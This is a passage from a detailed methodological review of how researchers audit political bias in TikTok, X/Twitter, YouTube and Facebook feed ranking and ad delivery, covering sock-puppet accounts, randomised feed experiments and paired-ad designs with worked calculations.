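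Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, an earlier version of the paper. They drew random samples of videos, with each video's chance of selection depending on its popularity. They measured popularity in 16 ways, such as likes, comments and the channel's followers, and made three versions of each measure, two of which gave newer videos extra weight, for a total of 48 models. The actual recommendations leaned further towards Republicans than any of the 48 samples, most of which leaned towards Democrats.

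They also calculated how large an advantage Republican videos would need in some unmeasured kind of popularity to account for the whole gap. It would have to be 9.4 times their advantage over Democratic videos on a combined measure of comments, likes, plays and shares. The calculation can't rule out a difference that large in data only TikTok can see, such as how long people watch. The researchers also checked whether Democrats were unusually drawn to Republican videos. In a sample of comments, 8.5% of those on Republican videos sided with Democrats, while 12.9% of those on Democratic videos sided with Republicans, a difference that could be due to chance.

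These tests make popularity an unlikely explanation, but they are less informative about supply. To represent supply, the samples would have to come from everything posted on TikTok, because a benchmark built from videos that TikTok had already recommended would reflect the feed's own selection. The 2026 article notes that its data can't show whether the gap comes from the algorithm's rules, the supply of content or something else.

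In *Political supply on TikTok*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025) measured supply directly by generating possible video identification numbers and trying them all, which gave them 3.6 billion US posts from October 2024 to October 2025. They estimated each political video's leaning from who commented on it. About 1% of posts were political, and these attracted 3% of views. Comparing what people posted with what they watched, they found no clear ideological bias, though moderate content drew a larger share of views than of posts.

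This weakens the case for a platform-wide tilt but doesn't contradict the audit. Total views could match supply even if new Democratic accounts saw more attacks on their own party than new Republican accounts did. The two studies also overlap by only a few weeks. Combining them, using each week's posts as the baseline for that week's recommendations, would be a better test than either alone.

The supply of content also affected the accounts' training. Ibrahim and colleagues matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok has more independent creators than officeholders, which might make it easier to recommend similar videos to accounts that watch independent creators. Researchers who control an account's behaviour therefore still need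 to match the videos it watches, even though they no longer need to match users.

The method does not always find a lean to the right. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account, reports that their 2023 audit of YouTube found a skew to the left. An audience can also create the appearance of platform bias. One of the researchers, Ibrahim, later examined a set of videos that seemed to show a shadow ban, in which a platform secretly limits a post's reach. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that a more engaged audience explained the pattern better than suppression did.

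### Whether artificial users choose as people do

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) raises an objection to audits that use automated accounts. Accounts that accept whatever YouTube recommends can drift towards extreme videos, but records of real browsing suggest that recommendations lead people to few of them. The paper's simulation suggests that this is because most users skip extreme videos they don't want, and the system then recommends such videos less. An account that accepts every recommendation doesn't give the system this feedback, so it follows a path that few people take.

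The TikTok audit is open to this objection. A Democrat might swipe past a video attacking Democrats after two seconds, but the Democratic-trained accounts watched every video for up to ten. Real Democrats might therefore see fewer attacks on their party than the accounts did. The gap between the parties would be less affected if Republicans skipped attacks on their own party just as quickly, but the audit didn't test whether they do.

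Ibrahim and colleagues compared their results with a survey of 1,008 TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side. This is weak support for the audit's results, because the survey asked people to remember changes over the previous year and the sample was not representative. People may also notice videos that favor their side more after their party has won an election.

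Auditors can make automated accounts more realistic by having them copy real people's choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had accounts watch the same videos as real users. Some accounts then continued with what the person had watched next, while others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, especially when those people watched a lot of it.

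An earlier YouTube audit, which Ye and colleagues also cite, trained accounts to mimic users at five ideological positions and found that the site recommended congenial content to partisans. This is compatible with YouTube having a moderating effect, because recommendations can lean towards a user's side but less than the user's own choices do. Later audits of X and TikTok found political tilts and congenial recommendations, but none compared what its accounts were shown with what particular people would have chosen for themselves. They therefore don't overturn the finding that YouTube has a moderating effect, and that finding doesn't show that X or TikTok has one.

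Researchers who use passive accounts reply that they are measuring something else. Ye and colleagues did not let their accounts interact with posts because clicks would start a feedback loop and make the groups harder to compare. Duskin and colleagues describe their results as the recommender's starting assumptions about an account, based only on whom it follows. They add that most Twitter users post little or nothing. But people who never post still click, like and linger, so they are not necessarily passive.

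GPT-4o selects what Morosini and colleagues' accounts engage with, but it may poorly imitate a Pennsylvania retiree or a student in Texas. Its instructions also encouraged it to act on at least one post in five, which is probably more than many people do. The researchers reply that their test of displayed details doesn't require a perfect imitation. If the model likes too many angry posts, it does so whatever age the account displays, and the error cancels when they subtract one group's results from the other's.

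The error cancels only if X's response to the displayed age doesn't depend on how the account behaves, and the differences between personas suggest that it does. If GPT-4o plays a moderate conservative as an angry one, the comparison is still a fair experiment, but it shows how X treats angry conservatives. The amplification figures are more vulnerable to this error, as Morosini and colleagues acknowledge, because the model's habits influence what X learns to recommend. The browser-extension study of real Twitter users in 2023 is somewhat reassuring because it also found a shift to the right for both left- and right-leaning users, although the shift was very small for right-leaning users.

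### Weighting personas to represent a population

An auditor can treat each persona as a stratum, multiply its system effect by the share of the target population it represents, and add up the results. Morosini and colleagues partly matched their personas to the population. They drew ages from census figures adjusted for how many people of each age use the platform, and political types from Pew's figures for each age and gender. But 14 personas are too few to represent a population. Nine political types, four age groups and two genders make 72 combinations, so at least 58 have no persona, and including race, education and location would add more.

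The choice of population weights affects the finding that X's ranked feed promotes right-leaning posts much less than it affects the finding about toxic posts. If the mix of personas within each political side stays the same, the overall amplification of right-leaning posts must lie between 22.3% and 24.5%, whatever the balance between the sides. The possible range is −17.0% to −1.4% for left-leaning posts and −4.0% to +80.3% for toxic posts.

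The auditor should average the contents of the feeds, weighted by each group's share of the population, before calculating the percentage change. Suppose left-leaning posts make up 10% of left-leaning users' chronological feeds and 4% of right-leaning users'. The changes of −1.4% and −17.0% would bring these shares to 9.9% and 3.3% in the ranked feeds. In an evenly divided population, the average falls from 7.0% to 6.6%, a drop of about 6%. Averaging the two percentage changes would instead give a drop of about 9%, because it gives them equal weight even though right-leaning users started with fewer left-leaning posts.

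The weighted result also assumes that a persona's feed is typical of everyone in its stratum. Personas of the same age, gender and politics could still differ in whether they follow football or read the news, and an auditor who runs only one of them can't measure how much those differences affect the feed. Running several personas per stratum and randomly varying their non-political interests would help.

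All of these accounts were new, whereas most real users have a history on the platform. A weighted average would therefore describe what newcomers would see in their first days or weeks, which could be very different from the served slant. The accounts in the TikTok audit also all displayed ages between 22 and 24. Weighting them by party could correct the balance between Democrats and Republicans, but it could not make them represent older users.

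Auditors could check these assumptions by running personas at the same time as a panel of real users and comparing the feeds within each stratum. If a persona's feed is 0.10 further right than the feeds of the people it represents, and those people make up 20% of the target population, the mismatch adds an error of 0.02 to the standardised slant. If the mismatch is the same in the ranked and chronological feeds, it would cancel out of the system effect.

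## Experiments that switch the feed algorithm on or off

Researchers can randomly assign which real users get the ranked feed. This avoids relying on invented users, as controlled accounts do, or on people who chose the feed themselves, as most panels do. The most detailed experiment of this kind took place on X, and its results suggest that switching a ranking algorithm off does not undo the effects of switching it on.

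### What random assignment balances

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,200 volunteers to decide who gets a ranked feed and who gets a chronological one. If half of the volunteers dislike having their reading chosen for them, about half of each group will dislike it, even though nobody asked them. Age, party and every other characteristic will also be roughly balanced between the groups, because the coin toss depends on none of them. Standardisation, by contrast, balances only the characteristics that an auditor has measured.

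The balance is approximate and improves as the groups get larger. If half the population has a trait, the share of people with it will typically differ by about 3 percentage points between groups of 600, and by about 0.3 points between groups of 60,000. Confidence intervals allow for these chance differences.

Researchers can randomly assign people to a feed, but some will use the other one. Some will drop out before the researchers measure anything, perhaps because of the feed they got. People who volunteer may respond differently from people who don't. Users in one group can also affect what the other group sees by writing or sharing posts, which researchers call spillover.

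In an experiment, random assignment makes yᵢ − xᵢ in the earlier formula for the system effect a fair estimate for the volunteers in stratum i. An auditor who wants the effect for all adults still has to standardise, weighting each stratum by its share of the adult population.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

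Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the design contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, some switched the algorithm on and the rest stayed as they were. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, some switched it off.

To find out what each feed contained, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that copied the first 100 posts from both feeds. A language model then labelled the posts and the accounts that posted them.

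| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Gauthier and colleagues compared each person's two feeds and estimate that the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0 point. If conservative posts count as +1, liberal posts as −1 and all others as 0, the algorithm moved feeds about 0.02 to the right. The corresponding figure for the automated accounts that role-played personas on X in 2024 was about 0.04.

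Both feeds still leaned left, at roughly −0.17 and −0.16, in a sample with 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. But conservative posts made up a larger share of political content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, rising from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. No mix of parties would therefore reverse the shift to the right, as was also the case for the Twitter users who ran a browser extension earlier in 2023.

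The next table shows participants' views and whom they followed at the end of the experiment. The first row is the average score for how much they prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are shares of participants.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
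|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised Republican priorities by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7) and the share following a conservative account by 3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0). It also raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points and the share with a negative view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Switching it off did not significantly change any of these measures.

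A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right when the algorithm was on. Partisanship and hostility towards the other party did not change in either experiment. The effects on opinion seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to test this reliably. Democrats saw the larger rise in conservative posts, so seeing more of these posts evidently did not affect everyone the same way.

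A result that is significant in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ. If the algorithm's effects were symmetrical, switching it off would lower each outcome by as much as switching it on raised it. In that case, a rough calculation from the published p-values gives about a 2% chance of seeing an asymmetry as large as the one observed for policy priorities, and about a 10% chance for the Trump investigations. The evidence of asymmetry is therefore weaker for the investigations.

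Combining the two experiments would have hidden the result, because three quarters of the participants were in the group where the feed made no clear difference. Across all participants, the algorithmic feed raised Republican priorities by only about 0.4 points on average compared with the chronological feed.

### Compliance, dropout and who took part

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those with the browser extension, which let the researchers see the feed setting, 89% were on their assigned feed. If 85% of each group used the assigned feed and the rest used the other one, the groups differed in use by 70 percentage points instead of 100. An effect of 4.7 points from being assigned the algorithm would then mean an effect of about 6.7 points from using it. The published estimates for people who complied support the same conclusions.

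About 22% of the people assigned a feed did not complete the study. The dropout rate was almost identical for the two feeds, but slightly higher for people who had to switch (22.7%) than for people who did not (20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues calculated Lee bounds to check whether this difference could explain their results. The method removes the surplus people from the group with less dropout, taking out the highest scorers in one calculation and the lowest scorers in another. The two results are the smallest and largest effects compatible with the difference in dropout. The method assumes that having to switch could make people leave but never made anyone stay.

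Here the surplus is about 2% of the people who stayed on their original feed. A rough version of the calculation for Republican priorities puts the effect of switching the algorithm on between 3.8 and 6.2 points, before allowing for chance. The researchers' own bounds also indicate that dropout does not explain the results. These bounds apply to people who would have finished the study on either feed, so they don't measure how the algorithm would have affected people who would have dropped out on both.

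All participants already used X at least several times a month, and their average age was about 50. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the experiment therefore gives no information about new users. Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on people who rarely open the app.

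### The gap between people who had chosen each feed

Without an experiment, an auditor would have had to compare people who chose the algorithmic feed with people who chose the chronological one. Comparing the participants who stayed on their original feeds shows what the auditor would have found.

| Outcome | Gap between people who stayed on each feed | Randomised effect of switching on |
|---|---|---|
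| Republican policy priorities | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Consider Trump investigations unacceptable | 3.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 7.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Follow any conservative account | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |

Compared with the randomised effect, the raw gap is slightly larger for priorities, about the same for Zelensky, and smaller for the Trump investigations and for follows, where it is half as large. Chance could explain all of these differences. But an auditor with only the first column could not have known that its figures were roughly right.

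In the experiment that switched the algorithm off, participants who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed ended with a score of 44.3% on Republican priorities, while those who had been on the chronological feed throughout scored 37.8%. The groups were 6.5 points apart even though both had just spent seven weeks on the chronological feed. Either the algorithm had influenced the first group before the study and the influence lasted, or people who choose the algorithmic feed are different to begin with.

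Some of the differences were demographic. Users of the chronological feed were more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and to be white (82% against 77%), and were a year and a half older on average. Standardising by these characteristics would remove their contribution to the gap, which is probably small. If graduates scored 10 points lower on Republican priorities than other people of the same race and age, the difference in education would account for 0.7 of the 5.5 points. If white participants scored 10 points higher than others, the difference in race would be narrowing the gap by 0.5 points, and adjusting for both would leave a gap of 5.3 points.

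Gauthier and colleagues used reweighting to test whether demographics explained why the two experiments had different results. They weighted people who started on the chronological feed to resemble those who started on the algorithmic feed, and vice versa. The results hardly changed. They also used everything recorded before the experiment to predict which feed each person had started on. The effects of switching did not vary significantly with the predicted feed, but did with the actual one.

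The recorded characteristics therefore don't capture most of what separates the two groups. The researchers suggest that people who want more control may both choose the chronological feed and react differently to the algorithm. No demographic adjustment would correct for that preference, or for years of past exposure to the algorithm.

Adjusting for party affiliation raises the problem discussed earlier, because the survey asked about it after many participants had spent years on the platform. Seven weeks on either feed did not change partisanship, which is some evidence that it is more like a confounder than a mediator, but the experiment was too short to rule out a slow effect.

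### How new follows contaminate the chronological feed

The people who switched the algorithm on had started following more conservative accounts, and a chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues therefore examined these participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed before the experiment.

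This makes the later chronological feed a poor baseline. Suppose conservative posts make up 15% of a person's chronological feed before they use the algorithm. After seven weeks of using it, conservative posts make up 24% of their chronological feed and 27% of their algorithmic feed. An auditor who compares the two feeds that day would attribute 3 points to the system. Measured against the original chronological feed, the effect is 12 points, of which 9 come from new follows. If the algorithmic feed had only 22%, the same-day comparison would even make the algorithm appear to reduce conservative content.

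The 9.0-point estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5), partly because only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study. Earlier use of the algorithm also affects the estimate that X's algorithm adds 2.9 points of conservative posts. Three quarters of the participants were using the algorithmic feed when they joined, so it could already have influenced whom they followed.

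The new follows also help explain the asymmetry, since people who switch the algorithm off keep the accounts it led them to. They are only a partial explanation, because the researchers did not randomise whom people followed. Opinions may outlast the reading that produced them, or the two groups may differ in personality. An experiment that switched the algorithm off and restored people's old follow lists would help separate these possibilities.

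### Twitter's long-running control group

Twitter once had a baseline that avoided much of this problem. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it randomly excluded 1% of accounts worldwide, and it assigned new accounts to the same experiment as people created them, so members of the control group had never had a ranked timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a treatment group of 4% of accounts, using data from April to August 2020. The control group had nearly two million daily active accounts.

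They measured amplification, which is how many more people a set of tweets reaches on ranked timelines than on chronological ones. If R is the number of people in the treatment group who saw at least one of the tweets on a given day, and C is the number in the control group, then

amplification = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 accounts for the treatment group being four times as large as the control group, and adding one person to each count avoids dividing by zero. If 40,000 people in the treatment group and 5,000 in the control group see a party's tweets, its amplification is about 100%, meaning that ranking doubles its reach. Because Twitter assigned the accounts at random, the two groups have the same expected mix of ages and parties, so the ratio needs no demographic adjustment to make them comparable.

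Huszár and colleagues applied the measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. It amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left in every country except Germany, where there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives.

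Dividing one party's gain by the other's removes the increase common to both. The Canadian Conservatives reached 2.67 times as many people as they would have on chronological timelines, and the Liberals reached 1.43 times as many, so ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 87% relative to the Liberals'. The equivalent figure for the British Conservatives is 30%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

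But when the researchers calculated amplification separately for each politician, they found no significant association with party. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each person once, no matter how many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and all figures are scaled to groups of the same size.

| | Party L | Party R |
|---|---|---|
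| People each politician reaches, chronological | 100 | 100 |
| People each politician reaches, ranked | 200 | 200 |
| Amplification of each politician | +100% | +100% |
| People who see both politicians, chronological | 0 | 50 |
| People who see both politicians, ranked | 100 | 25 |
| People the party reaches, chronological | 200 | 150 |
| People the party reaches, ranked | 300 | 375 |
| Amplification of the party | +50% | +150% |

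Suppose ranking doubles every politician's audience, but shows party L's two politicians to many of the same people and party R's two mostly to different people. A candidate who wants to know whether ranking puts them at a disadvantage needs the figure for individual politicians, while someone concerned with how many voters hear from a party needs the figure for its combined audience, which counts each person once. Neither figure measures slant, because a person who sees one Conservative tweet in a day counts the same as a person who sees fifty.

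Averaging over all users can also hide differences between them. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* divided a much smaller group of volunteers by their politics. For the 51 on the far left, the estimated amplification from ranking was 21.8% for messages from far-left accounts they followed. It was −11.2% for messages from right-leaning accounts they followed, although that estimate's confidence interval included zero.

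### Spillover from one feed to the other

People in Twitter's control group followed people with ranked timelines, who retweeted what ranking had shown them. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that users of a chronological feed are therefore still indirectly subject to the algorithm. Suppose ranking moves ranked feeds 0.10 to the right, and a fifth of the posts in chronological feeds are there because somebody found them through ranking. If those posts are 0.10 further right than the ones they replace, chronological feeds move 0.02 to the right, and the experiment finds an effect of 0.08 instead of 0.10.

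Huszár and colleagues expect spillover to make the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. They did not try to correct for it because the available methods would not guarantee an unbiased estimate for such a complicated system. Recruiting more people doesn't fix the error, since it comes from the connections between them. Researchers could instead assign everyone in a cluster of connected users to the same feed, although few clusters on a large platform are completely separate.

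The control group still received suggestions of whom to follow, personalised search results and notifications about tweets. If the follow suggestions moved both groups' timelines to the right, comparing the groups would not measure that effect. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking that the treatment group received in 2020 was partly a result of the experiment itself.

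### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

A large experiment on Meta's platforms tested only switching ranking off. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, researchers working with the company gave some consenting US users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed, while others kept the usual ranked one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, found that the chronological feed substantially reduced time spent on both platforms. It showed users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but did not significantly change their political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

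Participants had responded to invitations at the top of their feeds, so they were not a random sample of users. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the researchers weighted their main results by characteristics including predicted ideology, number of friends, political pages followed and days active. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, and the weights were meant to make the results apply to the wider population of users.

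On Facebook, sources on a user's own side made up 53.7% of the ranked feed and 48.1% of the chronological one. Sources on the other side also made up more of the ranked feed, 20.7% compared with 18.7%. Ranking therefore seems to have favoured partisan sources on both sides over mixed ones. These figures can't show whether ranking favoured the left or the right, because a shift to the right would raise the own-side share for conservatives and lower it for liberals.

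In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on had a clear effect on attitudes, but switching it off did not. The lack of change in attitudes on Facebook may therefore show only that switching an algorithm off has little effect, rather than that feed algorithms have little political effect, as many people concluded. The X result does not establish that Facebook's algorithm had changed people's attitudes earlier. Munger, a political scientist, adds in the newsletter *Never Met a Science* that even an experiment this large could not vary the platform's history or its effects on the people who create content.

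The ranked feed was a problematic comparator because Meta changed it during the experiment, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but did not mention these changes. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% from election day.

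The emergency changes probably explain part of the difference between the feeds, but not all of it. Election day came 40 days into a 91-day experiment. If the changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, without them the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This figure is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and election misinformation may have surged at the same time. The changes may also have affected slant. Another study from the same project, which Iyer also summarises, found that most sources of misinformation on Facebook had mainly conservative audiences.

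Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that readers could still wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation. The dispute continued with two of the study's authors, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics wrote that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and questioned how much control Meta had over the data.

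Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register hypotheses before an experiment. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have altered its ranking during the 2023 study without their knowledge. If it did, random assignment would still have made the two groups comparable, but the measured effect would be an average over several algorithms, one or more of which X might already have withdrawn.

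## Paired advertisements sent to the same audience

In an experiment on feeds, researchers assign people to a feed and measure what they see. In advertising, the content is fixed and the platform selects who sees it, so the audience is the outcome. Suppose a campaign asks for an ad to go to a list that is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 70% of the people who see it are Democrats. An auditor can balance the list, but weighting the viewers back to half and half would erase the skew that the platform's selection created.

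### How a platform selects viewers

An advertiser gives the platform a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as clicks. The budget rarely covers everyone in the audience. Each time a user could see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. On Meta's platforms, an ad's value in the auction depends on the advertiser's bid and the ad's predicted relevance to the user, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). If the value were the bid multiplied by the relevance, an ad with half the relevance would need twice the bid to win. The advertiser would then pay more to reach people who seem unlikely to respond, so a fixed budget would reach fewer of them.

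A single ad's audience can skew Republican for reasons other than relevance predictions. Other advertisers may have been bidding heavily for Democrats, or more Republicans may have been online that day.

### The paired design

To rule out those explanations, an auditor builds an audience with equal numbers from two groups and buys two ads with different political content. Both ads run from the same account at the same time, with the same audience, budget and objective. The auditor then calculates one group's share of each ad's viewers and subtracts one share from the other.

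If shops are bidding heavily for Democrats that week, the Democratic share of viewers might fall from 50% to 45% for both ads, but the difference between the ads would still be zero. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes this design as the only known way to separate the delivery algorithm's role from market competition and timing. The design is better at showing that a skew exists than at measuring its size. In a crowded auction, an ad with slightly lower relevance may lose many more users than it would in a quiet one, so the same algorithm could produce different gaps in different weeks.

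The design doesn't control for differences between the ads, such as their pictures, wording, linked pages, and users' predicted and actual reactions to them. The auditor also has to avoid any setting that lets the platform treat the ads differently. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* criticises an earlier study for using automatic placement, which lets Meta's system choose where each ad appears, such as on Facebook or Instagram.

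To test whether a difference could be due to chance, write p₁ and p₂ for the Democratic shares of the two ads' viewers, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of viewers, and p for the Democratic share of all the viewers combined. Then

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If 540 of one ad's 1,000 viewers and 480 of the other's 1,000 are Democrats, p is 0.51 and Z is 0.06/0.0224, or about 2.7. If there were no skew, Z would be more than 2.58 from zero less than 1% of the time. With the same shares but only 500 viewers per ad, Z would be 1.9, below that threshold. The formula treats viewers as independent draws and ignores variation between runs of the same ad, so auditors should run several copies of each ad.

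### Political ads on Facebook in 2019

Facebook told advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw their ads, but not their party. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2021), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, used location to infer party. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which list party registration, they uploaded the names of Democrats from one part of the state and Republicans from another. They also made audiences with the parties swapped, to balance out regional differences.

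*Ad Delivery Algorithms* used copies of ads from the presidential campaigns of Bernie Sanders, a candidate for the Democratic nomination, and Donald Trump, a Republican. Democrats made up 69% of the Sanders ad's viewers and 39% of the Trump ad's. An earlier version of the paper (2019) also reports that Democrats made up 47% of the viewers of a neutral ad encouraging people to vote. The Sanders ad's share was therefore 22 points above the neutral ad's, and the Trump ad's was 8 points below it. The 30-point difference between the two campaign ads does not show how far each was from the neutral ad.

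The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to click on these ads, so some of the skew may be what an advertiser would want. In most of their other experiments, they asked it to reach as many people as possible. For a week in August 2019, they sent the Sanders, Trump and neutral ads to two audiences of more than 30,000 people each, one that Facebook had classified as liberal and one it had classified as conservative. The table shows the first day's results for the conservative audience.

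| | Trump ad | Neutral ad | Sanders ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reached | 7,588 | 6,584 | 4,772 |
| Cost of showing the ad 1,000 times | $10.98 | $12.65 | $15.39 |

The Trump ad was 13% cheaper than the neutral ad, and the Sanders ad was 22% more expensive. By the end of the week, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964. The pattern reversed in the liberal audience, where the Sanders ad ended up costing $21 per 1,000 users reached and the Trump ad more than $40. When Ali and colleagues compared the ads at equal numbers of users reached, the ad that didn't match the audience's politics cost 2 to 3.5 times as much as the other.

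Users' reactions might have caused these differences, so the researchers also ran ads that looked identical to users. Each showed an American flag and led to a government page about registering to vote. But when Facebook's software checked the linked page, the researchers' server sent it content from either the Sanders or the Trump campaign site. Facebook still skewed delivery towards the matching side, and the mismatched ad cost 1.4 times as much to show to the same number of people.

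Facebook's classification of an ad was therefore enough to produce a skew. Ali and colleagues' conclusion that it was the main cause is less certain, because the test with identical ads lasted two days and covered about 6,600 people in one city, and they didn't measure how much of the skew in the real ads came from users' reactions. Ads with a larger share of "likes" and "loves" among their reactions were cheaper.

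The skew appeared in all nine further combinations of ad and audience the researchers tried, though it tended to be smaller in audiences of more than 10,000 daily users. They found no significant skew among political donors. They suggest Facebook may have known too little about those people, but this test also used two audiences instead of four.

Facebook did not dispute the pattern. "Ads should be relevant to the people who see them," its spokesman Joe Osborne told the *Washington Post*, as quoted in Northeastern University's *Facebook has already decided how you're going to vote*. He added that campaigns could reach the audiences they wanted with the right targeting, objective and spending. Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, replied that optimising for relevance also means optimising for Facebook's profit. Osborne's answer is reasonable for a campaign raising money from its supporters,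 but a campaign trying to persuade opponents may have to pay far more than its rival does to reach the same people. US broadcasters must offer candidates for the same office airtime on equivalent terms, but Ali and colleagues note that this rule doesn't cover online platforms.

### What has changed since 2019

The study describes Facebook in 2019, and auditors might not be able to repeat all of it now. In January 2022, Facebook removed targeting options that referred to causes, organisations or public figures related to political affiliation, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024). These probably included some of the interests used to build the 2019 audiences, although Facebook did not publish a full list. Advertisers could still upload lists of names, so the voter-record method remained possible.

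Sapiezynski and colleagues found that before the 2022 midterm elections, political advertisers spent millions of dollars targeting or excluding people through interests that closely tracked party or race. A delivery algorithm could use the same kinds of interests. They also describe a new EU law that bars the use of data revealing political opinions in both targeting and delivery. But an algorithm that never receives such data might still learn that fans of a certain singer respond to one party's ads. Limits on targeting can also increase the platform's influence, because when the target audience is broader, the platform's algorithm decides more of who sees the ad.

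Audits of other kinds of ads have had more effect on Meta. After researchers found racial and gender skews in job and housing ads, the US Department of Justice sued the company. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to reduce such skews in housing ads, and it later extended this effort to job and credit ads. The settlement doesn't cover political ads. An outside reviewer checks compliance by comparing the people who saw each housing ad with those who were eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the reviewer receives no information on costs. A similar review of political ads would therefore miss the price differences found in 2019.

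*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections that did not target either gender. The male share of viewers was 3.1 percentage points higher for populist parties' ads than for comparable ads from other parties. The paper measures this as a 6.2-point difference in the male share minus the female share.

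Bär and colleagues ran a regression on ads that parties placed for their own purposes, so it can't cancel out the effects of competition and timing as paired ads do. They controlled for the ads' content and timing, the country and the age groups targeted. But a party can reach mostly men without selecting a gender, for example by choosing interests that more men have. Unless the controls captured this, the regression would count it as an effect of the algorithm. Controlling for content could also hide some of the algorithm's effect, if the algorithm sends ads with certain words or images to men.

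### When auditors have to guess who people are

Few US states record race in their public voter files, so auditors often infer it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. When Imana and colleagues applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters, about half of the people it labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black.

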